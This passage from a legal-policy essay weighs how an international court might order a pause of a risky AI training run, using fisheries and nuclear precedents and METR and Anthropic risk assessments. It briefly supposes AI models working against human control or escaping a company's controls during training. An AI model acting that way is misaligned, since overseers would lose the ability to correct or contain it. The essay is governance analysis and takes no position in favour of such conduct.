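A judge who followed Laing would have the hardest decision. In 1999 the judges knew the tuna stock was in poor condition and doubted only whether it was recovering, whereas here independent reviewers think the risk is probably low. The judge could still find a credible threat, because the possible harm is extreme and the reviewers do not trust the evidence of safety. A limit on training would then be closer to the tuna order than a complete halt would. For instance, the company might be allowed to continue until it had used as much computation as it did for its last model.

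Under Treves's approach, State A would need evidence that the model could cause serious harm during the 90 days, perhaps because the company was already using early versions to write its own software. Treves counted every catch from a declining stock as part of the harm, but a half-trained model that stays on the company's computers has not yet hurt anyone, and the company can delete it. His caution would allow the judges to act on such evidence without proof, but if State A had none, he would probably vote as he did in the MOX case.

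Under the due diligence reading, State B could not rely only on the best guess. The effort required depends partly on how severe the harm would be, so even a small chance of a very grave outcome calls for serious precautions. State B might have to make the company accept independent tests at fixed points in the run. If the company had to pass each test before continuing, the order would come close to a conditional halt.

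The Johor Strait order provides a template, since it combined an expert study with a direction not to cause serious harm. But those experts had a year, and this training run has only six months left. An AI order would have to require a very early report or pause the run until the experts had finished. Otherwise the company might complete the model before it received their advice.

A halt is easiest to order under the strong principle but also hardest to lift, because State B must prove that no harm will result. The reviewers have found that the company's evidence cannot confidently rule out misalignment. After 90 days the company might have better evidence, but it would hardly have proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have yet to agree on how to test whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. A temporary order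 could therefore become a permanent ban.

### No depleted stock

In the tuna case, all three states admitted the danger and had once agreed on quotas, which gave the Tribunal a starting point. AI has no agreed measure of danger and no agreed limits. Cotra argues that companies and outside experts lack even a shared understanding of the current risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In the Anthropic example, the closest thing to agreement is that the risk was probably low, which favours the respondent.

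State A could reply that the absence of a baseline is partly the developer's fault. In November METR published a second, more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the study on how much AI was speeding up AI research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

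That reason is respectable, but it leaves an applicant state unable to prove its case. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ dealt with this problem by allowing Britain to rely more freely on inference, because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lay. An AI court could do the same if State B withheld the company's test results. This is less drastic than reversing the burden of proof, since State A would still have to present facts from which the judges could infer a danger.

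Even with full access to the evidence, judges would find it hard to interpret and combine after a few days of hearings. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it.

The redactions also complicate the remedy of exchanging information. In the MOX case, Ireland wanted information about a nuclear plant in a neighbouring state and was not trying to build one itself. But State A may have its own AI companies, and details of how State B's company trains its models could help them catch up. If the aim is to slow a dangerous race, a court should probably send the details to independent experts and give State A only their conclusions.

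A treaty could create a baseline by limiting computation, which inspectors can count much as they count tonnes of fish. This limit would become outdated as developers learned to train more capable models with the same computation. A limit based on what models can do would track the danger more closely but would lead to more disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how one might arise. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If lawyers had to prove that a model had crossed such a threshold before a court could order a halt, the training run might end before they had done so.

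### Sudden harm

The tuna stock had declined for decades, and scientists could follow the trend. The risks from AI might grow with much less warning. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", so a larger model could behave differently from the smaller ones it had tested. Cotra adds that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because self-improving AI might become far more capable in that time.

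Both states can use the possibility of sudden harm in their arguments. State A can argue that a court that waits for signs of danger may have no chance to act on them. Laing's version of urgency supports this argument, since he required only that the harmful activity be imminent, and the training has already begun. State B can answer that a harm that might happen at any time, or never, gives no particular reason to act in these 90 days, and that State A's reasoning would make any large training run urgent from its first day.

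A court could avoid both extremes by asking when it would lose the ability to prevent the harm. A fish stock can pass a point after which it no longer recovers. For an AI model, such a point might come when the company gives it access to outside networks or puts it in charge of the company's own research. If State B promised that neither would happen before the arbitrators met, the court could reasonably let the training continue, just as ITLOS declined to halt the MOX Plant in 2001 after hearing British assurances. But inspectors would have to be able to check the promise, and it would not be enough if the model could escape the company's controls during training.

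State A might also point to a trend, as Treves did with the tuna, because Anthropic's risk rating rose from very low to low within six months. The rise suggests that its models have become more dangerous, but a company can also raise its rating because it has examined its models more closely. Two ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they are weaker evidence than the decades of catch records for the tuna.

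### What a pause would cost State B

Under the catch limits of 1999, Japan caught fewer fish and collected less data. If training were paused, the company in State B might lose its lead over its competitors, perhaps permanently. Its chips would sit idle, and it might lose customers and staff to foreign rivals. State B's government might also believe that a delay would endanger its national security. An order to protect State A from an uncertain harm would therefore impose a fairly certain harm on State B.

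A pause in training is easier to reverse than many other stops. The company can save the model's current state and resume from it, whereas fish that a fleet has caught are gone. Cotra notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing one kind of training, reinforcement learning, to improve safety. This suggests that a temporary slowdown is feasible, although a company that slows down voluntarily, at a time it chooses, gives up less than one that must obey a foreign state's request.

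Competition is harder to deal with. If State B's company stops for 90 days while one in State C continues, State C may build the dangerous system first, perhaps with less care. The Tribunal faced a milder form of this problem in 1999 with countries outside the dispute, and could only urge the parties to seek agreement with them. Scher and colleagues address the problem in AI by building their coalition around the United States and China. A court deciding a dispute between two states could not bring in a third, but it could at least make the order reciprocal. The tuna limits bound the applicants as well as Japan, and an AI court could likewise bar State A from running anything larger than State B is allowed to run.

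The value of a pause also depends on what people do during it. Suppose the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and that a 90-day pause costs State B $1 billion. The expected loss from the run is $10 billion, ten times the cost of the pause, but the pause prevents none of that loss if the company simply waits and then resumes the same run. If tests during the pause reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth, the expected benefit is $1 billion, which equals the cost of the pause.

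No court could decide a case this way, because nobody can estimate the first number with any confidence. But the calculation shows why an order that only stops the chips from running could be worse than one that also requires an investigation. The order should let the company keep testing its existing model, as the special chamber in the Ghana case let existing wells operate under monitoring.

### What a treaty would have to spell out

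States that wanted a court to be able to halt AI training would have to settle most of these questions in advance. Above all, they would have to accept the court's jurisdiction before any dispute arose, because a government whose companies are ahead in AI is unlikely to consent afterwards. They would also need a court or panel that already exists, because if it took 90 days to appoint the judges, a developer could finish a short training run first.

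The treaty should define the activity that triggers the duty. The main trigger could be a computation limit, with a capability test for models that become dangerous below it. The parties would have to revise both regularly. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the first large run, since a developer could otherwise keep the first run below the limit and add the dangerous abilities afterwards.

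They should also divide the burden of proof explicitly. States have agreed to this before, in the 1992 OSPAR Convention on the north-east Atlantic. Druzin and colleagues point out that states wishing to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that it would create no hazards. For AI, the applicant might have to prove that a run exceeds the limit and that an independent evaluator with full access cannot rule out serious harm. The respondent would then have to suspend the run unless it proved that the specified safeguards were in place.

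METR's October review would not meet the test in that clause, because it was based only on the company's report. An evaluator with the access METR received for its November study might meet it. The respondent could realistically defend itself, since it would have to prove that particular safeguards exist rather than that there is no danger at all. It would also have a reason to cooperate with the evaluator, provided the treaty allowed the court to draw inferences against a state that refused access.

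The length of a suspension and the conditions for resuming training need as much care as the conditions for ordering a suspension. A 90-day limit would have little effect if the applicant could get the suspension renewed indefinitely on the same evidence. The treaty could require new findings for each renewal and name the tests that would end the suspension early. It would also have to require each state to give its government power over private developers, because an international order would bind State B but not the company that owns the chips.

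"Prudence and caution" could still help a court where these terms proved incomplete. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies text warns that researchers may invent forms of AI that fall outside its definitions or need far fewer chips. Suppose a company in State B invented one and began a training run below every numerical limit, and the treaty also contained a general duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm. A court could then hold that prudence and caution required State B to disclose the method and have it tested, even though the run was within the limits. To order a halt to the run on that basis, the judges would have to go further than ITLOS did in either the MOX case or the Johor Strait case.
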